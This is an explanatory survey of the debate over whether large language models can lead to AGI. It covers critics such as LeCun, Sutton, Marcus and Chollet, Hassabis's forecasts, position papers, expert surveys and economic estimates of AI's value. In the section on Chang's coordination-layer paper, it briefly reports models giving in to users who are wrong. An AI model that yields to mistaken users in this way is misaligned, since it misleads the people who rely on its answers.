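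Data on AI agents fitted LeCun's formula quite well at first. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. This implies that the task length an agent can handle 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can handle 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured about 20 minutes at 80% and 55 minutes at 50%. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that curves of success rate against task length can't show whether it does, because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the risk seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

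JEPA also accumulates errors when its predictor works from its own earlier predictions, as Assran and colleagues and Maes and colleagues both report. Both groups deal with this by having the system observe the world again after one or a few actions. An LLM agent does much the same when it runs its code and reads the error message. Compounding errors therefore don't favor JEPA over an LLM, though they are a good reason to give any system frequent feedback.

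### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and David Silver played a central part in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players. In April 2025 they published "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which called for systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports. Sutton argued against LLMs more bluntly that September, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an LLM imitates what people would say but has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show that it chose badly.

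During pretraining this is literally true. The next token is already on the page, and nothing the network outputs can change it. A reinforcement learner acts, and the world responds. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, is a simple example:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the total future reward that the agent expects from situation s. The agent takes an action, receives a reward r, and arrives in a new situation s′. The part in brackets is the difference between the outcome and what the agent expected. The constant α sets how far the agent adjusts its expectation, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The agent can learn without anyone showing it a good move. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

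The best evidence for this approach comes from games. AlphaGo started from records of human play, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that teach themselves to a renewable one. His interview is quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

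Go, however, has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator that needs very little computing power. Sutton's own "big world hypothesis" explains why what worked in Go might not work elsewhere. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it operates. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason. If they are right, a successor to AlphaZero would have to learn in the real world, where learning is much slower and mistakes can do serious harm. It would also need a reliable measure of success in a hospital or an office, which LLM developers lack for open-ended work.

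However, developers now train LLMs by reinforcement learning too. A model that gets a reward when its proof is verified or its program runs is learning from consequences, even if it started out by imitating people. Silver himself contributed to AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by further training a pretrained language model with the reinforcement learning method behind AlphaZero.

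This answers the claim that LLMs never learn from consequences, but not the complaint that they stop learning once released. Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and thinks networks' tendency to forget old skills when they learn new ones is "totally curable". Many people at the labs also regard continual learning as a missing piece. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to add it to an LLM or start again without one.

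### Marcus: networks need symbols

AI has had two traditions almost from the beginning, neural networks and symbolic software, as Marcus explains in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He has argued for thirty years that neither is enough alone and that AI needs a "neurosymbolic" combination of the two.

Marcus, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, likens an LLM to a multiplication table. A table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 14. He grants that LLMs generalise modestly, but they were much better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit ones. The long multiplication that children learn doesn't have this weakness, because its steps apply to any digits. The Tower of Hanoi has a similar rule. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the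 n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575, but the same few lines of code work for three disks or for twenty.

Marcus's best recent evidence is an experiment at Tufts University that he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. It compared robot-control models derived from LLMs with a hybrid that used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic planner to choose moves. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best LLM-derived model 34%. On a four-block version, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other models never did. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

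This is the pattern Marcus predicts. But the puzzle has a short, exact rule, so it favours a symbolic planner about as much as any task could. A leading LLM can also write and run the few lines of code needed to solve it, which the robot models could not do.

Marcus counts OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which can both run code, as accidental vindications of his view. The clearest recent case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's checker as an older, "hyper-literal" kind of computing. No human could have checked the proof by reading it, so Lean's symbolic checker was indispensable.

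But Lean's checker only accepts or rejects steps, and something else has to propose them. Lean dates from the early 2010s, and, as with the tools around Claude Code, the new development was a model that could use it. The labs trained a general model to write in formal languages and use existing tools, rather than building a symbolic reasoner into the architecture. Marcus was right that reliable reasoning benefits from explicit symbols, and many deep learning enthusiasts dismissed this too quickly, but the labs were right to pursue it by training a general model.

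Marcus's forecasts have held up less well than the approach he recommends. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the method was running into its limits. In 2024 he wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau and that the bubble would begin to burst within 12 months. Neither the plateau nor the collapse came when he said it would. By December 2025 he was calling LLMs useful, but a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Proof checkers do not refute that view, because most work has no equivalent of Lean, and it is still unknown whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

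### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

In May 2026 LeCun quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity* carries the remark). François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC-AGI puzzles, had turned a similar idea into a formal definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure is an average over tasks of

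generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures intelligence as a ratio. The numerator is how much a task differs from anything the system has met before, and the denominator is how much its designers built in and how much practice it had. A chess program that plays perfectly after a billion games may therefore be less intelligent than a child who plays tolerably after ten. Chollet objects to most benchmarks because a developer can get a high score by adding training data, and the score doesn't show how it was achieved.

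Driving is a good example. Transformer's reporter qualified for a licence test after 50 supervised hours, or perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The software in Waymo's robotaxis has driven over 200 million miles on real roads, more than 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. That software isn't an LLM, and it learns partly from experience, as Sutton and Silver recommend, so Chollet's objection also counts against some of the alternatives to LLMs.

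His own proposal is program synthesis. Given a few examples of a new task, the system searches for a short program that reproduces them, and a neural network suggests which programs to try first. This closely resembles Marcus's hybrids because it combines a neural network's guesses with a program's exact rule.

Someone who accepts Chollet's definition can still doubt that it matters for AGI, if AGI means a system that can do most valuable work. Each person has to learn to drive separately, but a developer can copy a trained network to a million cars, so even very inefficient training may be worth paying for once. LLMs can also pick up a new format or an invented rule from a few examples in their input. This is efficient learning of a limited kind, although it depends on an enormous amount of earlier training. Chollet's objection is strongest where practice is scarce, as in a firm's undocumented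 habits or a new field of science, because developers can't buy a billion examples in advance, however much they spend.

### Whether language models delayed AGI

In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because leading labs stopped publishing their research and LLMs drew money and people away from other AI research.

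Some of this is easy to believe. Jerry Tworek, who helped to develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left because he thought that such a commercial company no longer had room for fundamental research. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). But the alternatives are no longer short of backers:

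| Company | Founder | What it is pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models based on JEPA |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | Agents that never stop learning |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek | Continual learning |
| Ndea | François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Program synthesis guided by neural networks |
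| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and others | New approaches beyond current LLMs |

Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first round and that World Labs has raised $1 billion. Silver sought about $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that his company is valued at $5 billion. These sums are small beside what the labs spend on LLMs but very large for such young companies. They reflect investors' hopes and don't show which design works. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

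It is hard to know what researchers would have done without the LLM boom. The boom also paid for chips, software and expertise that its critics now use. LeWorldModel, for example, is built from transformers, as most LLMs are. It trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip, so a lack of money can't have held up an experiment of that size. More importantly, Chollet's charge that LLMs delayed AGI by years assumes that AGI needs a different approach, which is the point in dispute.

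## The view that some pieces are missing and no one knows which

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but keep building on LLMs, because they expect AGI to be a language model plus something else. The best known of them is Demis Hassabis, the chair and former head of Google DeepMind. They disagree about what is missing, and finding it may require a discovery whose timing no one can predict.

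### Hassabis's list and his dates

In January 2026, Hassabis expected "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he named four gaps they would have to fill: continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning, and more efficient use of the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. He told Kantrowitz that a system should keep the important parts of that text, as the brain does. He also said that nobody had yet solved continual learning that changes the model itself. DeepMind's game-playing systems, one of which kept learning on top of what it already knew, gave him hope, though he conceded that games are much easier than the "messy real world".

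In April Hassabis told the start-up investor Y Combinator that he couldn't imagine the field deciding in a couple of years that LLMs had been a dead end, but that "one or 2 things" might still be missing. The AI Corner, which quotes him, lists much the same missing abilities and adds steady performance across all domains. In May he told Semafor that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that planning in images rather than text was "almost certainly going to be needed". LeCun has a similar view of what is missing, but Hassabis wants to add these abilities to foundation models rather than replace the models.

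Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have changed much more than his list of missing pieces. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces several of the dates, and the latest comes from a Wall Street Journal profile published in Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

| 2026 | Hassabis's estimate | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
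| April | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 | *DeepMind CEO* |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The near end of his estimate came forward by about three years and the far end by about seven, though only nine months had passed. In May he attributed the change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to agents that were starting to work. That is a reason to expect faster progress, but an agent with frozen weights still doesn't learn continually.

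Hassabis has kept a high standard for AGI. His "Einstein Test", which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes, would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and check whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That makes his forecast of "two to three years" bolder than Brockman's, which covers only work on a computer.

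### Sutskever and Vinyals

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and, in 2024, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had been through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. According to the summary in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he expected more data, parameters and computing power to keep bringing progress, but thought they were unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. So the field was, as Transformer quotes him, "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought one of the most basic problems was that models generalise far worse than people do.

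Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, The Decoder reports.

Hassabis mostly lists abilities that developers could add to a model they already have, while Sutskever describes a fault in how the model learns. If developers found a way to update an LLM's weights every night without erasing its old skills, they would have supplied continual learning, one of the abilities on Hassabis's list. But if the model still needed ten thousand of a firm's invoices to learn what a new clerk learns from ten, the fault Sutskever describes would remain. Another model could learn a task from ten examples but forget it the next day, and it would still lack continual learning.

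Vinyals's "learning from experience" could mean either of these. It is harder to argue that his other item, real breakthroughs, is still missing now that AI has produced results such as the blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which Genewein and colleagues list. Anyone who doesn't count that proof as a breakthrough has to say what would count. Hassabis, at least, asks for new conjectures and theories.

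Investors are funding several answers at once. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 new research labs that had raised $23 billion between them within two years. Safe Superintelligence accounts for $8 billion of reported funding, and fewer than 35% of the labs had released a commercial product. In August 2026 a partner at one of Sutskever's investors said he had access to the most important new model of the year, and people linked this to an unverified rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes covered the story in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Hints from a company's own backers are weak evidence. But if the rumour and the headline were right, Sutskever's answer would be a language model with something added, which is roughly what Hassabis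 expects.

### Evolution or a change of paradigm

Whether a missing piece fits into the current design depends on what counts as the design. Genewein and colleagues define it as a large pretrained transformer, fine-tuned and then frozen, together with the written reasoning, retrieved documents and tools that improve its answers. They count a change as an evolution of this design if a very large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and better decision-making by agents all qualify, and Genewein and colleagues expect AGI to need some of them.

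Their examples of a paradigm shift include pretraining by reinforcement learning, explicit world models, and hardware that imitates the spiking signals of neurons. Sutton's programme and LeCun's would therefore probably count as shifts, while every item on Hassabis's January list is an evolution. But this sorting depends on how many people are working on an idea, not on how hard it is, and a problem can occupy thousands of researchers for decades without being solved. The sorting also puts world models in both categories, as an evolution if agents acquire them within the current design and possibly as a shift if researchers build them in explicitly.

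Forecasters can extrapolate scaling because they have years of measurements to fit a curve to, but they have no measurements for a design that nobody has invented. Researchers are also likely to search hardest for a new paradigm after the current one hits a ceiling, so the date of the next one depends on when that happens, which is also unknown. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict such shifts and their effects.

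Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the current design in AIXI, an idealised agent devised by their co-author Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^−k, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but pretraining on a very broad body of text roughly approximates its prediction, and reinforcement learning or agent software might supply the planning. On this argument, nothing in theory obviously stops the current paradigm, with continual learning and world models added, from going past AGI. They call the argument neither complete nor conclusive, and do not rule out that fundamental shortcomings will appear soon. AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power, so it gives little indication of how much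 a real machine would need.

### A coordination layer, or a team of agents

Two position papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning place the missing piece outside the network. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, accepts LeCun's view that LLMs do only fast, automatic pattern completion, but thinks that slow, deliberate thought needs exactly such a store of patterns to work on. What LLMs lack, in his view, is a layer above them that calls up the right patterns, checks that the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of commitments, and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. Chang scores how firmly the input ties a model to a pattern:

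S = ρ − d − γ log k

Here ρ is how strongly the cues in the input call up the pattern, d is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, k is the number of cues, and γ is the penalty for adding more cues. The model follows whichever pattern scores highest, whether that is a habit from training or a new rule in the input. Chang gave leading models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and all of them then answered 11 to 8 − 3.

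The experiment shows how easily a few cues can redirect a model, but not that poor coordination is the main obstacle to AGI, since a sensible person would also answer 11. Chang's better evidence is that training in reasoning did not stop models from giving in to users who were wrong. GPT-5.1 gave in in 11.4% of cases, and the rate had risen as models improved. But that model is a year old, and developers already add checkers, stored notes and supervising agents to LLMs. Chang may be describing engineering that is under way rather than an undiscovered principle.

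Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for many specialised agents instead of one scaled-up model. A single model has to compromise between tasks that pull its parameters in different directions. They compare it with a router that sends each task to a specialist. With N training examples, they put the single model's error at roughly N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. They put the error with K specialists at roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest subtask.

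Suppose D is 20, d is 4 and there are ten specialists. Leaving out constants, 100 million examples give an error of about 0.40 for the single model and 0.10 for the team. With only 10,000 examples, the single model has the lower error, 0.63 against 1.00. The team's advantage therefore depends on having plenty of data, and also on a router that hardly ever makes a mistake.

A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes the single model cannot discover the subtasks. Large networks can learn to use different parts for different inputs, and "mixture of experts" models, which contain their own router, do so by design. The proof also leaves out how learning one task can help a model with another, which is the main reason to train a general model. Finally, the proof assumes separately trained specialists, but many teams of agents are copies of one LLM with different instructions.

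### What the surveys asked

AAAI, an association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

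The headline makes a stronger claim than the question supports. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and "scaling up" leaves out new components, so Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" while remaining certain that a foundation model will be at the heart of AGI. The question also gave no date. Respondents could skip themes, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots. If the AGI questions had similar response rates, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

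Since then, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has grown from under an hour of human work to at least 16 hours, and AI has proved famous conjectures. This doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, because much of the progress came from reinforcement learning rather than from scaling alone, and long-term memory is still missing. Almost 62% of those who answered another question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. That view has held up less well, because the labs reached research-level mathematics by training a general model and used symbolic tools mostly to check its work.

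In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), assuming this happens within the century. "Every" is a much stricter test than the "most" in OpenAI's charter, which explains part of the gap between these dates and the lab leaders'. The panel also answered before the proofs of late 2026. Still, its median dates are about two decades later than Hassabis's, even though its milestone requires neither a new theory of physics nor an athletic body.

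### What follows if no one knows

Both sides of this debate are prone to arguing from ignorance, which means treating the lack of proof for one side as proof for the other. Nobody has shown that LLMs cannot reach AGI, but that does not show that they can. Likewise, the lack of proof that they will reach it does not show that something is missing. Transformer describes the case against further scaling as largely a hunch that such a crude strategy could not create superintelligence. If critics have only that hunch, it isn't enough to support LeCun's flat denial. Brockman's claim that the question is settled also needs more support than a curve of falling prediction error.

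Admitting ignorance doesn't make all dates equally likely, however. Suppose that researchers have a chance p of finding any given missing piece in a year, and that they search for all the pieces at once and independently. The chance that they find all n pieces within t years is then

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

| Yearly chance for each piece | One piece, 3 years | Two pieces, 3 years | One piece, 10 years | Two pieces, 10 years |
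|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 7% | 65% | 42% |
| 30% | 66% | 43% | 97% | 94% |

At a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year, AGI within three years is fairly unlikely if one breakthrough is needed and very unlikely if two are. The yearly chance matters even more than the number needed, and there is hardly any data to estimate it from. Counting the transformer in 2017 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024 as the last two breakthroughs gives a rate of about one every seven years. The search now has far more people and computing power, and AI has begun to help, so the rate could be much higher. Hassabis's latest dates make sense only if the rate has risen, or if he now thinks the known methods may be enough.

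The claim that no one knows also needs evidence. Experts who contradict one another can't all be right, but one of them may be, and for good reasons. LeCun and Amodei both offer arguments that people can check, and those arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

The view that something is missing is hard to test if its holders can name a new gap whenever a model fills an old one. They can avoid this by saying in advance what a model without the missing piece will fail to do. One such test of Sutskever's complaint would count how many examples a model and a person each need to learn the same unfamiliar job. Hassabis's Einstein Test is already specific enough for a model to fail, but a model could pass it and still be unable to remember last week's work.

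## The argument that language models are valuable whether or not they lead to AGI

If a language model helps with a company's invoices well enough and costs less than the alternative, the company gains whether LeCun or Brockman is right about AGI, even if the technology never advances further. Some people conclude that the dispute over AGI has little practical importance. Whether that follows depends on how much value they have in mind, and on how a machine that can do some of the work compares with one that can do all of it.

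### Who makes the argument

Semafor's commentary *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) makes the argument most bluntly. It agrees with LeCun that scaling LLMs won't produce superintelligence, but disagrees with him that this matters much. In its view, LLMs are here to stay despite their flaws, and Meta has to get good at scaling them because this is now "table stakes", a minimum requirement for competing. That is a good reason for Meta to build LLMs, but a weaker reason to think they are worth the money, since companies that copy one another can all overspend.

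Jensen Huang made a similar argument on an Nvidia earnings call in August 2026. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he called milestones such as AGI "kind of senseless at this point" and proposed asking whether AI is "doing productive and useful work" and "generating profitable tokens". Nvidia sells the chips that generate the tokens, so it benefits if customers buy without waiting for AGI.

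Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in February 2025. His test was whether AI would bring economic growth of 7% or 10%, as in an industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*. By November 2026 he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", at least about how much AI might change the economy and politics, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He still judges AI by its effect on the economy, but he now seems to expect much more from it.

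The most developed version of this argument comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than as something like a separate species. "Normal" technologies can still be important, and the paper counts electricity and the internet among them. Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. LLMs are an invention, a code editor built on one is a product, and diffusion starts when people use the editor to make simple apps. In a later article, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits arrive when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI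 Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects this to take decades, because so many things have to go right between a more capable model and a useful result.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the thesis of their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* as the claim that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. However, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doubts that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. So he doesn't go as far as Semafor. In his view, what AI eventually becomes could matter a great deal, but people don't need to know it to use present models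 well.

People who reject the LLM route to AGI can still accept this argument. LeCun and Marcus both call LLMs useful. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that the pursuit of AGI with ever-larger models is running into limits of energy, water and data. They propose small language models instead, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters. Developers would train each one on a single field, using explicit maps of how the field's concepts relate, and a general model would pass each question to the right specialist models.

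In his introduction to an article by the futurist Ramez Naam (Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the debate about runaway self-improvement matters much in practice. He thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects anyway. This sounds similar to the argument that AI is valuable without AGI, but it can't support that argument because Smith is forecasting something beyond AGI.

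### Three claims about value

People who say that LLMs are valuable without AGI may mean only that the models have some value. This is true if people do some tasks better or more cheaply with an LLM, even after counting the price of the LLM, and hardly anyone in this dispute denies that they do.

They may also mean that organisations should build LLMs into their work now. This is a stronger claim, because connecting a model to a company's records, training staff and checking results all cost money, and a better model may come out next year. A tool can be useful to people who use it occasionally without being useful enough to justify reorganising a department around it.

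The strongest claim, that LLMs without AGI will repay what developers and their investors are spending, doesn't follow even from enormous benefits. Suppose an LLM saves a lawyer $100 of work, and competition between developers pushes the price down to $1. The lawyer or the lawyer's clients gain $99, but the developer may not cover its costs. Returns to investors therefore depend on prices and costs as well as usefulness, and need separate examination.

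People often confuse the three claims. Kahn reports that Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the consulting firm Cognizant, thinks the pressing question is whether companies can capture the value AI already offers. Cognizant puts this value at $4.5 trillion of American labour productivity if businesses implement AI effectively. That figure is an estimate of what is possible, and Cognizant earns money by helping businesses implement AI. If the figure were right, it would support the case for integration, but it wouldn't show who would receive the money.

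### Adding up the tasks

The usual way to estimate the value of a tool that can do only some things is to add up the tasks:

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of all spending and makes them 30% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 3% less. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem, and it works well for small changes. The formula has no term for general intelligence, so a model that can do only one thing adds value in proportion to how much people spend on that thing.

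The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize the same year, estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years and save an average of 14.4% on each:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

A famously low estimate of the productivity gain is 0.66% over a decade. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that would still be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is enough to establish that LLMs have some value.

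Acemoglu's inputs are now largely out of date. He took them from the studies available in early 2024, when people mostly used LLMs as chatbots. Agents have since gone from doing software tasks of a few minutes to doing tasks of many hours, which should raise the share of tasks affected and the saving on some of them.

Other forecasters chose very different inputs. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Goldman Sachs projected an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year over a decade, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected barely 0.5. Scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek reach 18% growth a year. AI Frontiers describes this as 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, which it gives as 0.71%. But Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the annual gap is more than 200-fold.

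The forecasters disagree about each part of the formula. Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones, which have a clear measure of success, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, where success depends on context and may not show for years. He expects AI to help little with the hard ones. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming able to do harder tasks over time. The OECD's economists think that licensing, liability and insurance rules will slow adoption even where AI can do the work. Goldman Sachs expects investment to overcome such obstacles if the returns are good.

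Only the dispute between Acemoglu and Korinek is about how general AI will become. Splitting the share of tasks into two factors separates this dispute from the one about adoption. Suppose AI could help with 40% of tasks, organisations use it for a quarter of those, and it saves 30% each time. The gain is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 3%. Doubling the number of tasks AI can help with would raise the gain to 6%, and so would getting organisations to use it for half of the tasks it can already help with. This is the arithmetic behind Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment. While adoption is low, there is a lot to gain from increasing it, even without any progress towards AGI.

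*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that adding up cost savings leaves out the most important effects, especially those on research. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, productivity can keep growing for years, and the critique suggests that even a fairly mild change of this kind could double its growth rate. The objection is fair over long horizons, but Acemoglu's omission matters less over short ones. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include research and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. The contribution is small because new ideas take time to build up and research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. They think this figure is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some ways research and automation speed each other up.

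### What integration adds

The cost saving in the formula depends on the organisation as well as the model. For example, an insurer's staff might spend $60 of working time on each claim letter (the figures are invented). A model can draft the letter for $1, but someone still has to spend $15 of time finding the policy and pasting in the facts, and $20 checking the draft. The total is $36, a saving of 40%.

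If the insurer connects the model to its records, supplying the context costs perhaps $1 instead of $15, and the saving rises to 63%. If software then compares every sum and date in the letter with the records, so that staff read only the doubtful cases, checking might fall to $5. The letter would then cost $7, a saving of 88% with the same model. If setting this up cost $50,000, it would pay for itself after about 1,700 letters, so it wouldn't be worth doing for a firm that sends 200 a year.

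Companies can gain more from redesigning work around AI than from using it to speed up each step. Nadella argued at Davos in January 2026 that companies have to change their workflows along with the technology. Information in a large company moves up slowly through departments and specialists, and he expects AI to flatten that flow (Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*). New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, while older ones have better data, relationships and know-how but must change more of how they already work. Angelo also cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies reported getting nothing out of AI. This is consistent with Nadella's argument, but also with the models not being good enough.

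Some of the obstacles lie outside the company. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical images, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to use such a system still has to deal with device regulation, insurers' payment codes and who is liable when the software misses a tumour. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation 20. Adopting AI might take less time because it can do some of the paperwork involved, though people would still have to settle liability.

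None of this shows that an organisation should start now. TechTarget advises IT managers that second movers can learn from the first movers' mistakes, as Apple did with the iPhone after BlackBerry. But clean records and automatic checks should keep their value when a better model replaces the old one, so not all of an early investment is at risk. A company can also reduce the risk by keeping control of what it adds to a model. Raj (2026), in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*, reports Nadella's view that firms should be able to embed their own knowledge in models they control, without depending on one supplier.

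Expecting AGI soon can weaken the case for integrating LLMs into a company's work now. If a system could learn a job as a good new employee does, by reading the manuals and asking colleagues, companies would have less need to rebuild their processes for it. A company that expects such a system in two years might sensibly wait, but it has more reason to do the tedious work of integration if it expects LLMs to stay roughly as they are.

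### Why the remaining tasks limit the gain

The main objection to the argument is that adding up tasks treats each one as if it were separate. Suppose that a solicitor spends four hours a day drafting and four hours with clients and in court. If an LLM makes the drafting free, the solicitor can take on twice as many cases, but no more than that, however fast the model gets. If a share s of the working time becomes free and all of a job's tasks remain necessary, output rises by a factor of

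1 / (1 − s)

Freeing 50% of the time doubles output, freeing 90% multiplies it by ten, and freeing 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The last few tasks are therefore worth more than all the others together, whereas in the simple sum every extra tenth of the tasks is worth the same. The high value of those last tasks is a strong reason to care whether AI becomes general.

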